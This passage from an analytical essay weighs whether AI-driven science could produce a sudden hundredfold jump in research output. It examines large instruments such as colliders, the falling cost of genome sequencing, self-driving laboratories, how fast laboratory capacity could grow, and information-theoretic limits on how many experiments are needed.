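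Even that is generous, because much of the early period was spent on things other than design. CERN's feasibility study ran from 2021 to 2025, and its *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) says that France and Switzerland still have to hold public debates and study the land. Member countries also have to agree on the money. In September 1970, when CERN was planning an earlier accelerator, CERN Courier described an impasse over where to put it, with only half of the member states in favour of the project. An AI could draft better proposals, but governments would still have to agree to them.

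The choice of machine also depended on results from the previous one. Blondel recalls that in 1996, CERN physicists considering what should follow the LHC gave little attention to a circular electron collider. That changed after two smaller colliders showed in 1999 that electron rings could produce far more collisions than LEP had, and early LHC data ruled out a heavy Higgs boson in 2011, which meant that a fairly low-energy ring could produce Higgs bosons in large numbers. A clever enough physicist might have predicted the higher collision rate by calculation, but ruling out a heavy Higgs required the LHC.

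Fabrication is harder to speed up. The LHC needed 1,232 main magnets, each 15 metres long, and factories took years to make them. A better magnet design still has to go through prototypes, tests and a production line. But construction also takes longer because CERN can spend only so much each year. If a boring machine advances 15 metres a day, one machine would need more than 16 years to dig 90.7 kilometres, but eight could do it in about two, once workers had sunk the shafts. With unlimited money and quick agreement, builders might therefore finish in well under 14 years, though they would be very unlikely to finish in one or two.

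Collecting the data also takes a minimum amount of time, because precision improves only with the square root of the number of events. FCC-ee should produce about 6 trillion Z bosons, heavy particles that carry one of the basic forces. That is about 350,000 times the roughly 17 million that LEP's detectors recorded, and it should make some measurements up to 500 or 600 times as precise, in line with Blondel's estimate of "a factor of 500 or more". This gain would come decades after physicists first proposed the machine.

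### Instruments that shrank or improved quickly

Genome sequencing is the best contrast to accelerators. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of sequencing one human genome at the centres it funds.

| Date | Cost per genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million |
| October 2008 | $340,000 |
| October 2009 | $70,000 |
| October 2015 | $1,200 |
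| May 2022 | $525 |

The cost of sequencing a genome fell a hundredfold in the two years to October 2009. If a field's output depended only on how many genomes it could afford to sequence, output would have made the kind of jump that the forecast rules out.

The earlier sequencing method read DNA fragments in at most a few hundred channels at once. The newer machines fixed millions of fragments to a surface and read them all at once, using far less of the expensive chemicals. Sequencing could become so much cheaper because reading a molecule takes very little energy or material, and the old method wasted a great deal of both. A proton ring has much less waste to remove, because the protons' momentum and the magnetic field determine its size.

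The sudden fall in sequencing costs also had a long history. In 1997, two chemists at Cambridge thought of what became the leading method, and the first commercial machines using it went on sale nine years later. Faster thinking might have shortened that period, but the inventors also had to make the chemistry work. Validated findings did not increase as fast as sequencing costs fell. The FDA approved 18 new drugs in 2007 and now approves about 50 a year. Many things besides sequencing affect that number, but researchers still need cells, animals or patients to find out what a gene does.

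Cryo-electron microscopes improved without getting smaller. Researchers freeze a protein in a thin layer of ice, photograph thousands of copies with a beam of electrons and combine the pictures into a three-dimensional structure. Around 2013, cameras that could count single electrons, together with better software, made the pictures sharp enough to locate individual atoms. Laboratories could fit the new cameras to microscopes they already had. The number of structures researchers published each year using this method rose from around a hundred to several thousand within a decade, doubling about every two years. This growth was fast, but too slow to count as a jump. A top microscope still costs several million dollars.

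Telescopes have had both types of improvement. Photographic plates recorded only 1 or 2 per cent of the light that reached them, while the electronic detectors that began to replace them in the 1970s record up to about 90 per cent. This made existing telescopes around 50 times as sensitive without larger mirrors. No detector can record more than 100 per cent, so astronomers cannot repeat this gain, and collecting much more light now takes bigger mirrors. The Extremely Large Telescope in Chile will have a 39-metre mirror and gather about 15 times as much light as a ten-metre telescope. It should open around 2030, more than 20 years after its design began.

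Accelerators may yet shrink as well. In a plasma accelerator, a laser or particle beam passes through a gas of charged particles and creates a wave that accelerates electrons. In 2019 a team at Berkeley gave electrons 7.8 GeV in 20 centimetres, which would have taken about 370 metres in the Stanford accelerator. Theorists proposed the method in 1979, but nobody has yet built a plasma collider. Engineers would have to link many plasma stages, handle positrons as well as electrons, and produce dense beams thousands of times a second. An automatic discoverer could help with all of this through calculation, but each solution would need testing on real beams.

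### Instruments designed by AI

AI programs have already designed instruments that people had not thought of. Mario Krenn leads the Artificial Scientist Lab at the University of Tübingen, where his programs search through possible arrangements of lasers, mirrors, crystals and detectors. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that the programs have designed experiments that no physicist had managed to devise. These experiments produce complex quantum entanglement, in which the states of several particles are linked, and researchers have since carried out many of them. People often needed weeks to understand why a design worked, until the group wrote Theseus, a program that presents its designs as simple diagrams.

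This testimony comes from someone who developed the programs, but it is important evidence because experimenters made the designs work. It also comes from a field where testing is easy, since a quantum optics experiment typically fits on a table and a laboratory can often build a new arrangement from parts it already owns.

Gravitational-wave detectors are much harder to rebuild. They use lasers to compare the lengths of two long arms, which change very slightly when a ripple in space passes through. The American detectors, called LIGO, have arms four kilometres long. Rainer Weiss worked out the basic design in 1972, and LIGO made the first detection in 2015. In 2025 Krenn and two colleagues published computer-generated designs for new detectors. None has been built, but in simulations they could observe up to 50 times the volume of space covered by the best design used for comparison.

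A small improvement in such a detector can produce a large increase in discoveries. If it can detect black hole collisions from twice as far away, it covers eight times the volume and records about eight times as many collisions. A hundredfold increase needs only a 4.6-fold increase in range, and the 50-fold gain in Krenn's simulations corresponds to about a 3.7-fold increase. This is the best case for an automatic discoverer in a science of large instruments, because a better arrangement of the same kind of parts might bring a huge gain. But engineers spent years tracking down unexpected sources of noise to reach LIGO's present sensitivity, and a simulation can include only known sources.

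### More from the same collisions

An automatic discoverer would not have to sit idle until the next collider opened. CERN already holds about a million terabytes of LHC data, and physicists have used machine learning for years to pick out rare events. A 2018 review in *Nature* compared five searches for particular decays of the Higgs boson with and without it. In one of them, machine learning raised the strength of the signal from 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations. Because the strength grows with the square root of the amount of data, this was worth 85 per cent more collisions:

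(3.4 / 2.5)² ≈ 1.85

Across the five searches, the benefit was equivalent to 15 to 125 per cent more data. Later methods have done better. In 2019 physicists expected the upgraded LHC to detect pairs of Higgs bosons with a significance of 4 standard deviations. By 2025 they expected more than 7, largely because of better analysis, including neural networks that recognise the debris of particular particles. By the same formula, that improvement is equivalent to having three times as much data.

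These are large savings when a year of running costs over a billion francs, but they are far short of a hundredfold gain. The gains should also shrink as the analysis approaches the limit of what the data can reveal. The LHC produces up to a billion collisions a second and can store only a tiny fraction of them, so no later program can analyze the rest.

In future, AI could help choose which data to keep. CERN and the French company Mistral plan to train a "Large Physics Model" on billions of simulated collisions, according to *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026). They have announced no budget or timetable. An upgrade due around 2030 should increase the number of collisions tenfold, according to the same report. By the rules above, that would make measurements about three times as precise and raise the heaviest mass within reach by about half.

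Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, argues that the bottleneck in high-energy physics has already moved from collecting data to managing its complexity. If so, an automatic discoverer might speed up the field considerably during its first few years. However, Duraisamy does not measure this shift, and the claim applies best to questions the LHC has enough energy to answer. No analysis can find a particle too heavy for the LHC to make, although precise measurements can sometimes reveal its indirect effects.

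### How much of science depends on giant machines

The sciences most like particle physics get most of their important data from a few very large instruments, and each new instrument takes decades. They include gravitational-wave astronomy, much of the astronomy of faint and distant objects, and research on fusion power with large reactors. In these fields, an automatic scientist is very unlikely to multiply research output a hundredfold within a year or two of its arrival, unless it can get far more from existing instruments by changing a component, as astronomers did with electronic detectors.

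Shiltsev and Zimmermann count about 140 accelerators used for fundamental research worldwide. In 2019, only seven of them were colliders like the LHC. Many of the others produce X-rays or neutrons for visiting teams of chemists and biologists, who may need a machine for only a few days. Better planning could help those teams learn more from each visit, and they can often work on something else between visits.

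Fields that depend on giant machines make up a small share of research spending. CERN's budget was about 1.15 billion Swiss francs in 2020, less than 0.05 per cent of the roughly $3 trillion the world spends each year on research and development. If all such fields together cost 20 times as much as CERN, they would still account for less than 1 per cent. Their discoveries may be disproportionately important, but even if their output stayed flat, that would not prevent the total number of findings from rising a hundredfold.

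Most chemistry and biology relies on instruments that a single university or company can buy, and some of these can improve quickly, as DNA sequencers have. In drug trials and studies of ageing, researchers wait for patients or animals rather than instruments.

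## Robot laboratories and how fast testing capacity can grow

Where researchers can buy their instruments, as in most of chemistry and biology, the forecast depends on how fast they can add instruments and the labor to operate them. Robots could supply the labor, and in a self-driving laboratory software also chooses what the robots do next. Such a laboratory might complete more experiments a day and need fewer experiments for each result.

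### How the loop works

PoLARIS, a self-driving laboratory at North Carolina State University, searches for ways to make light-emitting crystals only billionths of a metre thick. As NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* explains, the researchers choose the ingredients and set the goal, in this case the brightest crystals that contain no lead. The rest follows a cycle that King describes for self-driving laboratories in general:

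1. A statistical model predicts, from the results so far, how bright the crystals from each possible recipe would be.
2. The software picks the next recipe, a combination of ingredient amounts, temperature and reaction time.
3. It turns the recipe into commands for the equipment.
4. The ingredients react in a tiny droplet that flows through the system.
5. Instruments measure the light that the new crystals give off.
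6. The software adds the result to the model and starts again.

In the second step, the software weighs promising recipes against uncertain ones. Suppose the model predicts a brightness of 70 for one recipe, give or take 2, and 65 for another, give or take 15. A common rule adds the uncertainty to the prediction, giving scores of 72 and 80, so the laboratory tries the second recipe. It may turn out brighter, and even if it doesn't, the result improves the model where its predictions were most uncertain. This kind of search is called Bayesian optimisation. In NC State (2026), Milad Abolhasani, who leads the PoLARIS group, describes the simpler rule of picking the experiment most likely to find the wanted material.

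In one 12-hour run, PoLARIS did 120 experiments, or one every six minutes, and found the brightest crystals of their type. The university contrasts this with the years people can spend finding a handful of promising materials, but nobody tested the robot against chemists looking for the same recipe.

### More experiments a day

The largest reported gain in throughput comes from a robotic water tank that engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described in 2019. The tank drags objects through water and measures how they vibrate, which matters for structures such as the pipes that connect a drilling rig to an undersea well, according to MIT News. It planned its own follow-up experiments and completed about 100,000 in its first year. Times Higher Education's *Robot era nears as machine conducts 100,000 experiments a year* (2019) quotes the engineers' estimate that a doctoral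 student in a similar MIT laboratory would do at most 1,000 in five years. By that estimate, the tank worked about 500 times as fast as a student.

The engineers said this was more than all other laboratories in their field combined had done. If research output rose in proportion to the number of experiments, the study of vibrating pipes would have had its hundredfold jump in 2019. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told Times Higher Education that papers claiming such a paradigm shift usually turn out to be "more interesting solid work". He was judging a new paper, not the years of research that followed it, but the tank did not lead to any well-known revolution in fluid dynamics.

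Dixia Fan, who led the 2019 study, has since helped to build a faster system in China. Its results suggest that running more experiments brings a less than proportional gain. *Embracing Flow Unsteadiness* (Han, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes eight parallel tanks in which mechanical fins learn to swim. Together the tanks run 18,000 trials a day, about 66 times the average rate of the MIT tank. With the same learning method, one tank took 4.46 hours to reach a set level of skill and eight took 2.62 hours, so eight times the equipment made learning 1.7 times as fast. The single tank also reached 93 per cent of the eight-tank system's final score, though its results varied more from run to run.

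Amdahl's Law would give that 1.7 if tank time made up just under half of the single-tank total and computation took the rest. Alternatively, many of the extra trials may have given the software little new information. The software affected the final score more than the tanks did. When the group removed the stage in which the program processes its recorded data between trials, the score fell to 67 per cent of its full value.

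Some gains in throughput need no extra equipment. In a flow reactor, chemicals react as they move through a tube. Engineers used to let each reaction settle before measuring it, so a ten-minute reaction took 20 to 30 minutes to yield a single measurement, Abolhasani told AIChE's *Speeding Up “Self-Driving” Labs*. His group now changes the conditions and takes measurements continuously. This yields at least ten times as much data as earlier self-driving laboratories did, according to NC State's *Prof. Abolhasani and Colleagues Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery*. Ten times the data is probably less than ten times the information, because measurements taken moments apart tend to be alike. Still, a clever system could find this sort of improvement and spread it to many laboratories within months.

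### Fewer experiments for each result

Researchers measure the benefit of choosing experiments well with the acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs / experiments the new method needs

Both methods have to reach the same result, such as a catalyst of a given strength. The reference method is often random search, which tries recipes blindly. If one recipe in 100 is good enough, random search needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding one, because the chance that all 69 fail is 0.99⁶⁹, or about half. A method with an acceleration factor of 6 would need a sixth as many, or about 12.

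Six is the median in the largest survey of such figures. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, collected 33 published acceleration factors, which range from 1.3 to 100. They conclude that the factor tends to rise with the number of variables, such as temperature or the amount of each ingredient. That makes sense, because blind search gets hopeless quickly as the possible combinations multiply. Grouping their 33 figures gives a less tidy picture:

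| Number of variables | Published figures | Median acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 |
| 5 to 7 | 9 | 5 |
| 8 to 10 | 4 | 11.5 |

Only seven of the 33 figures come from physical experiments run for the comparison. Their median is 18, three times the median of the whole set. The rest, including the highest figure of 100, come from replaying old data or from computer models. That figure comes from a simulated search for metal films, which needed 100 steps to match 10,000 random ones. The factor also depends on the target researchers choose. One group testing the toughness of plastic structures got 18 with one target and 56 with another, from the same experiments.

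The bigger difficulty is that scientists do not search at random. Only two of the 33 figures involve people. In one, an algorithm found the best temperature for a reaction in ten trials, while experts needed 13 or 14, a factor of 1.3. The other, also 1.3, compares people with random search rather than with an algorithm. Adesiji and colleagues describe a better comparison, in which 50 expert chemists and an algorithm tried to raise the yield of a reaction with ten variables. Over the first five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15 per cent higher than the algorithm's. By the 15th experiment the algorithm was ahead on average, and within 50 it had found the best conditions, which no chemist did. The gain over an expert is therefore probably small in simple searches and substantial in complicated ones.

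Needing fewer experiments does not always save time. An algorithm that learns from each result has to wait for it, so its 12 experiments may have to run one after another. If each takes a week and the laboratory has 69 reactors, random search finishes in one week and the algorithm takes 12. Choosing several experiments at once shortens the wait, though each is then chosen somewhat less well. Needing fewer experiments helps most when each one is quick or expensive.

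### When the robot has finished

An experiment adds to research output only if someone interprets its results correctly. The best-known dispute over this concerns A-Lab, the robotic laboratory in Berkeley that attempted to make 58 materials in 17 days. Its builders reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had made 41 of them. The following year, Josh Leeman and colleagues published a reanalysis of the X-ray data in *PRX Energy* and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought the software had misread the X-ray patterns, and that many of the supposedly new compounds were known ones whose elements were arranged in a less orderly way than the predictions assumed. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, replied that people could analyse the samples better, but that the project had aimed to show what a laboratory could do by itself.

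The original title of the A-Lab paper included the phrase "novel materials". Connor Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT who builds such systems, cites it in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (2026) under a title that mentions only "inorganic materials". He concludes from the episode that understanding a result can be as hard as getting it. But the episode is weak evidence for the forecast. The robots worked, and critics attacked the interpretation of the results, which an automatic discoverer would by definition handle as well as a good scientist does.

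In biology, the gap between the number of ideas and the number of tests is wider. King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden used a program to search about 60,000 recorded facts about baker's yeast for patterns. The program produced 1,933 hypotheses about how amino acids affect the yeast, for instance that extra arginine would protect it against lithium. Language models designed the tests, and robots grew the yeast and measured its chemistry. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcome for nine hypotheses, most of them about five amino acids. The group tested eight with new experiments and one with data they already had.

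In three of the nine cases, growth changed as predicted and a control substance did not have the same effect. Arginine made caffeine more harmful to the yeast, glutamate made the compound spermine more harmful, and aminoadipate gave some protection against formic acid. Arginine gave little protection against lithium.

Brunnsåker and colleagues tested fewer than one in 200 of their ideas, partly by choice, since they aimed to show that the system worked. But they write that experiments remain costly and that running more of them will require strict selection. People still prepared the stock solutions, moved some plates by hand, transferred data between unconnected machines, and checked each proposed experiment for safety. The group thinks better robots and software could take over the plate transfers and safety checks.

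Language models can also use cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments that customers order over the internet. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that its model GPT-5 had directed a cloud laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company. Over six rounds, GPT-5 tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein without living cells, and it brought the cost about 40 per cent below the previous best. This one useful result took more experiments than most people would have the patience to do by hand. An automatic scientist could start using every cloud laboratory on the day it was switched on, but their combined capacity is a small part of the world's laboratory capacity.

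Claims about the whole field go well beyond what these cases show. In a text republished by AZoM, Argonne National Laboratory wrote that its robots and AI could make discovery tens to hundreds of times faster. In the same text, the lab answered "Not yet" to the question of whether the whole system is faster than a human scientist.

| System | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| MIT towing tank | 500 times as many experiments a year | One doctoral student |
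| Eight linked tanks | 1.7 times as fast at learning a task | One tank |
| Continuous measurement in flow reactors | At least 10 times as much data | Earlier self-driving laboratories |
| Bayesian optimisation | 6 times fewer experiments (median) | Mostly random search |
| Argonne's platforms | Discovery tens to hundreds of times faster | Research without them (a hope, not a measurement) |

None of these gains was measured in validated findings per year. The tank's 500 and the survey's 6 can't be multiplied to give a gain of 3,000, because they describe different work and start from different baselines. Nobody has come near 3,000. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) asks researchers to report how long each batch took, how many machines ran in parallel and how many attempts failed, and to avoid ratios between unequal workloads. Most of the famous ratios omit some of this information.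 In biomedicine, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), a review article that has not been peer-reviewed, calls the evidence for a full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

### What still needs people

The experiments in these examples are all short and repeat the same few movements with liquids or a motor. Coley calls today's autonomous laboratories "fenced-in explorers", fast and reliable inside a space people have marked out for them. As a graduate student, he helped build a robot that made drug molecules by routes an AI had planned, but it worked only within narrow limits.

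He thinks the molecules people most need are mostly outside the range that robot laboratories can handle. Some take months or years to make. Powders stick, thick liquids clog, and some intermediate products fall apart unless someone handles them carefully. AI-written recipes also leave out much of what a chemist needs to know at the bench. An automatic discoverer would presumably write better recipes, but these physical handling problems would remain.

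Faults are a further problem, and experiments with more steps are more likely to fail. If an experiment has 50 steps and each works 99 per cent of the time, the whole experiment succeeds 61 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step it succeeds 95 per cent of the time, which still means about six failures in a night of 120 experiments. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) says that current designs often assume near-perfect automation. Engineers program a robot arm to reach for a vial at an exact spot, and if the vial has moved, the fault can stop all the later steps. Relying on exact positions also makes a laboratory hard to copy, because a second one needs the same layout, to the same precision, before the same program will run.

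Researchers disagree about how independent even the best systems are. Wu and colleagues put A-Lab at the fourth of five levels of autonomy, where people still intervene a little. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) puts it at the fifth and says it works entirely without human supervision. The same paper calls full autonomy an unacceptable risk at shared national facilities, where a breakdown is expensive and every visiting team brings a different experiment. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) discusses "dark" laboratories, which would keep running and handle their own faults, but says their ability to recover is still immature. King adds that a language model controlling equipment has to be more reliable than one that only writes, because a wrong command can break an instrument or cause an accident.

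Wu's group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California looked for a way to rescue a stuck robot remotely. Using only a camera on the robot's wrist and a 3D mouse, volunteers dealt with a half-finished transfer, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. The study was small and the faults were staged, but it gives some support to expectations of fast automation, because the arm was physically able to make the repairs and needed only guidance. Software that could see and steer as well as the volunteers would remove the need for human guidance without requiring new robots.

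Some experiments may never be worth automating. Ashu Singhal, president of the laboratory software company Benchling, told R&D World that experiments fall into rough thirds. In his view, companies should automate the first third themselves, because it repeats the same test, and can send the next third to outside contractors. The last third consists of one-off experiments that may never repay the cost of setting up a robot, so Singhal doubts that people will ever fully leave the laboratory.

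If the thirds he describes are independent of one another, doing a hundred times as many of the repetitive experiments and the same number of the others would raise the total 34-fold. But if every project needs all three in equal measure, Amdahl's Law limits the speed-up from automating the repetitive third to 1.5 times. Automating the contractors' third as well would raise the limit to three times.

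Singhal's company sells software to laboratories staffed by people, so it has a commercial interest in this picture. The thirds are also an estimate for today's robots. Most of the cost of automating a one-off experiment is the labour of programming and testing the set-up, and an automatic discoverer would make the programming very cheap.

R&D World also cites a survey by the Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit group that promotes collaboration in the life sciences industry. Only 1 per cent of the professionals surveyed said AI had value in the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and cells, and 13 per cent saw value in automating workflows and experiments. For regulatory paperwork the figure was 54 per cent. The alliance has some interest in finding such problems, because it exists to get companies to work together on them, but the pattern fits the other evidence. The answers reflect what people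 had noticed by 2026, so they are weak evidence of what is possible. Gains in routine work can already be large. For example, the drug company Merck's group for testing samples from vaccine trials reported a tenfold gain in efficiency after it rebuilt its work around automation on Benchling's platform.

### How fast laboratories could multiply

Robots could add capacity without new buildings by running existing laboratories' instruments day and night. A laboratory staffed for 40 hours a week is empty for the other 128, so running it continuously would allow up to 4.2 times as many experiments. The actual gain would be smaller, because many instruments already run overnight and all of them need maintenance.

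Beyond that, a field needs more equipment. Ordinary robot arms would probably not run short first. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, and a laboratory may need only one or two. But the number of robots in use worldwide was growing by only 9 per cent a year, and specialised instruments such as electron microscopes come from much smaller industries. Chemicals would be less of a problem where experiments use only droplets, as in PoLARIS, but studies of mice and patients can't be miniaturised in this way.

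Laboratory capacity has occasionally grown very fast. In March 2020 British laboratories were processing about 1,500 coronavirus tests a day. By the end of October the government reported capacity for about 500,000 a day, more than 300 times as many in under eight months. But the conditions were special. Every test was the same, money was almost unlimited, and many of the machines and trained staff already existed in universities and companies that had stopped their normal work. Research as a whole could not borrow machines in this way, because there is no comparable set of laboratories outside it to borrow from.

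Capacity grows more slowly when factories have to make the equipment, even in an emergency. The United States built about 2,100 military aircraft in 1939 and more than 96,000 in 1944. That 45-fold rise, a doubling every 11 months, took a world war and the conversion of much of the car industry.

Cost also limits how far testing capacity can grow. The world spends about $3 trillion a year on research. If a third of that goes on things other than labour, as in Jones's estimate, a hundred times as much capacity would cost about $100 trillion a year, most of what the world economy produces. Laboratories would have to become far cheaper first. If the three factors behind research output rose equally, capacity would need to rise only 4.6-fold. That would cost about $4.6 trillion a year, which rich countries could afford if they wanted it badly enough.

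Current plans are much smaller. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 by ordering the Department of Energy to link its supercomputers, data and laboratories, and to review which laboratories could run experiments directed by AI. The department's stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. That is ambitious for a government programme, but it is one-fiftieth of a hundredfold jump, spread over a period at least five times as long.

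Private companies have also started building robot laboratories. R&D World reports that Lila Sciences has raised $235 million for what it calls AI Science Factories, and that Medra has raised $52 million for robots that its chief executive says can operate more than 75 per cent of the instruments scientists already use. If he is right, robots could work in existing laboratories, and nobody would have to wait for new ones. In February 2026 Atinary announced a Boston laboratory with two autonomous platforms (SelectScience, *Atinary launches Self-Driving Labs in Boston*, 2026). A $20 million federal grant will let researchers across the United States run polymer experiments remotely at Argonne and the University of Chicago (Dailing, *Remotely operated, robotic lab receives $20 million National Science Foundation grant*). North Carolina State is setting up another centre, the SPEED Test Bed,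 which it presents as the next step after PoLARIS, for problems too complex for ordinary trial and error.

The three sums in that list add up to $307 million, about one ten-thousandth of the world's yearly research spending. The list is far from complete, and Coley mentions hundred-million-dollar seed rounds, the first large sums a start-up raises. But even if the true total were ten times as large and doubled every year, it would take about ten years to match what the world spends on research now.

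The time to a hundredfold rise depends on how fast capacity doubles and on how much more each laboratory produces:

years to a hundredfold rise = doubling time × log₂(100 / gain per laboratory)

Suppose that better software and round-the-clock work immediately make each laboratory five times as productive, and the number of laboratories then doubles every year. To reach a hundredfold increase, output must still rise 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings, which would take 4.3 years. Science has never grown that fast, but the increase would still be too slow to count as a jump.

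| Growth in laboratory capacity | No gain per laboratory | Fivefold gain | 25-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 per cent a year, like industrial robots | 53 years | 35 years | 16 years |
| 30 per cent a year | 18 years | 11 years | 5.3 years |
| Doubling every year | 6.6 years | 4.3 years | 2 years |
| Doubling every four months | 2.2 years | 1.4 years | 8 months |

The table assumes that an extra laboratory is as useful as the existing ones, but the eight tanks give some reason to doubt this. It also leaves out latency, which would further delay the extra results in fields with slow experiments.

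### Factories that build laboratories

People who expect doubling times of a year or less usually have in mind a different kind of growth, in which robots build more robots. Today people build them, and the supply of people grows slowly. If AI could run factories and robots could do the manual work, robots could also build the factories, power stations and laboratories they need. Output would then grow exponentially, doubling in the time the whole system took to produce a copy of everything in it.

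In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects AI first to direct human workers, who could produce several times as much as they do now with good instructions. Robots would gradually take over from them, with a doubling time on the order of a year at first and less as the technology improved. The early stage matters most here because it doesn't need advanced robots. An automatic discoverer could guide a new technician through a delicate procedure by headset, so the technician might be useful after days of training instead of years.

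Critics answer that the copying system has its own bottlenecks. Mines, chip factories and power lines take years to build, communities object to them, and new production lines rarely work properly at first. In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about explosive growth, meaning growth of about 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the recent rate for the world economy. They found it plausible if AI could replace most human labour, but thought that nobody should be highly confident of it. Even at that rate, laboratory capacity would take almost 18 years to grow a hundredfold.

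Scientists also disagree about whether research can work like a factory. Dion Antonopoulos, who runs Argonne's bioscience robots, imagines a warehouse of machines that can combine many kinds of experiment. But he is wary of industrialising research, because research follows "a meandering path" and laboratories have to change direction quickly. A warehouse built for this year's questions might be poorly suited to the ones that come up next year. General-purpose robots would reduce that risk. Ilke Arslan, who helps to lead the same programme, thinks humanoid robots might be working in laboratories in 10 to 15 years.

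When robot laboratories are built could matter as much as how fast they are built. If companies and governments spend the next decade filling laboratories with robots while AI still needs human scientists, an automatic scientist would start with many machines and could put them to better use within weeks. If it arrives before the robots are installed, it would have to start with laboratories designed for people. Even if the number of laboratories then doubled every year, there would be only four times as many after two years, and each would have to produce 25 times as many findings as a laboratory does today for total output to rise a hundredfold.

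## Needing fewer experiments: simulation, old data and better choice of tests

Laboratories could also produce more findings from the same number of experiments. Self-driving laboratories already save some experiments by choosing better recipes to test. An automatic discoverer might save far more by working out from theory or old records what people now have to measure. These savings could come quickly, because thinking needs no new buildings or technicians.

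### How much a better thinker could learn from the same data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, makes the boldest claim in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. It imagines an Earth where people as able as Einstein are common. One day the stars begin to flicker, one each second, and over about seven weeks they send some four million binary digits. Scientists spend the ten years before the next message studying the pattern, and come to suspect it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and from the fifth onwards they contain almost no surprises. The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and they never notice how much people have learned about them.

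The people in the story stand for an AI, and the senders stand for us. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data poorly. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal argues that this is wrong or at least misleading. A few frames show that the apple falls with constant acceleration, and the two-thousandth frame adds almost nothing. Other effects are too small for the camera to detect. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that each would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, while a light breeze pushes them billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured such an attraction in 1798, he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.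 The physicist accepts that an AI could deduce the laws of physics much faster than people did from the same experiments, but somebody would still have to do the experiments.

Yudkowsky's own story fits this objection. After years of work by most of the world's best minds, two theories of the first picture survive, and nobody can tell which is better until the second picture arrives. The third forces a major revision. The people in the story learn far more from each picture than we would, but they still have to wait for the next one.

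Yudkowsky has since helped make a more careful version of the argument. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, accepts that even brilliant minds would sometimes have to wait for results, but lists ways to wait less. A researcher can notice that old observations already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. She can run many quick, unreliable tests side by side, or combine several tests in one and untangle the results afterwards. She can also skip the test and build a device that works whichever of her ten best guesses is true.

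The supplement contrasts programmers, who test constantly because a test costs almost nothing, with space probe engineers, who think everything through first because they may get only one attempt. In research generally, scientists' time is expensive, so they may run an experiment that a month of thought would have made unnecessary. If thought became nearly free, they would run fewer experiments. The supplement's other example, the Human Genome Project, is less impressive because it finished only two years early, in 13 years instead of 15.

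The supplement's main example of learning from old data is general relativity. Mercury's orbit shifts about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's theory gave the right figure in 1915, so physicists had good reason to believe it before the eclipse observations of 1919. But they knew about the discrepancy only because astronomers had tracked Mercury precisely for generations.

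People had also drawn a wrong conclusion from the same data. Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted the position of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, proposed in 1859 that another unseen planet was disturbing Mercury's orbit. His reasoning was sound and the idea fitted the orbit, but astronomers searched for decades and never found the planet.

Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist at Caltech, argues in *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* (2026) that more ideas would hardly help, because ideas were never scarce and each new one needs a test. She compares discovery to looking for a needle in a haystack, and says AI trained on text only makes the haystack bigger. She expects AI to help science most through programs that simulate physics, which would reduce the number of tests needed. She therefore agrees with the forecast that testing is the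 bottleneck, but expects AI to relieve part of it.

### The fewest tests that could be enough

Information theory limits how far clever choices can cut the number of tests. Suppose that exactly one of N hypotheses is true, that all are equally likely, and that each test has k possible outcomes. On average, a researcher then needs at least:

tests needed = log N / log k

A yes-or-no test can at best halve a list of hypotheses, so 20 perfect tests are enough to cut a million hypotheses to about one. An instrument with a thousand possible readings could in principle do the same in two tests. Yudkowsky accepts this limit and argues that people are far from reaching it.

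Real tests sometimes give the wrong answer. For yes-or-no tests that are each wrong with probability p, *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) gives the number needed, which is accurate for long lists:

tests needed ≈ log₂ N / (1 − H(p))

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H(p) is 0 for a perfect test and 1 for a test no better than a coin toss. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that no method can do much better. A researcher who accepts a 5 per cent risk of choosing the wrong hypothesis can cut the number of tests by only about 5 per cent.

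| How often each test is wrong | Tests needed to find one hypothesis in a million |
|---|---|
| Never | 20 |
| 10% of the time | 38 |
| 20% | 72 |
| 30% | 168 |
| 40% | 686 |

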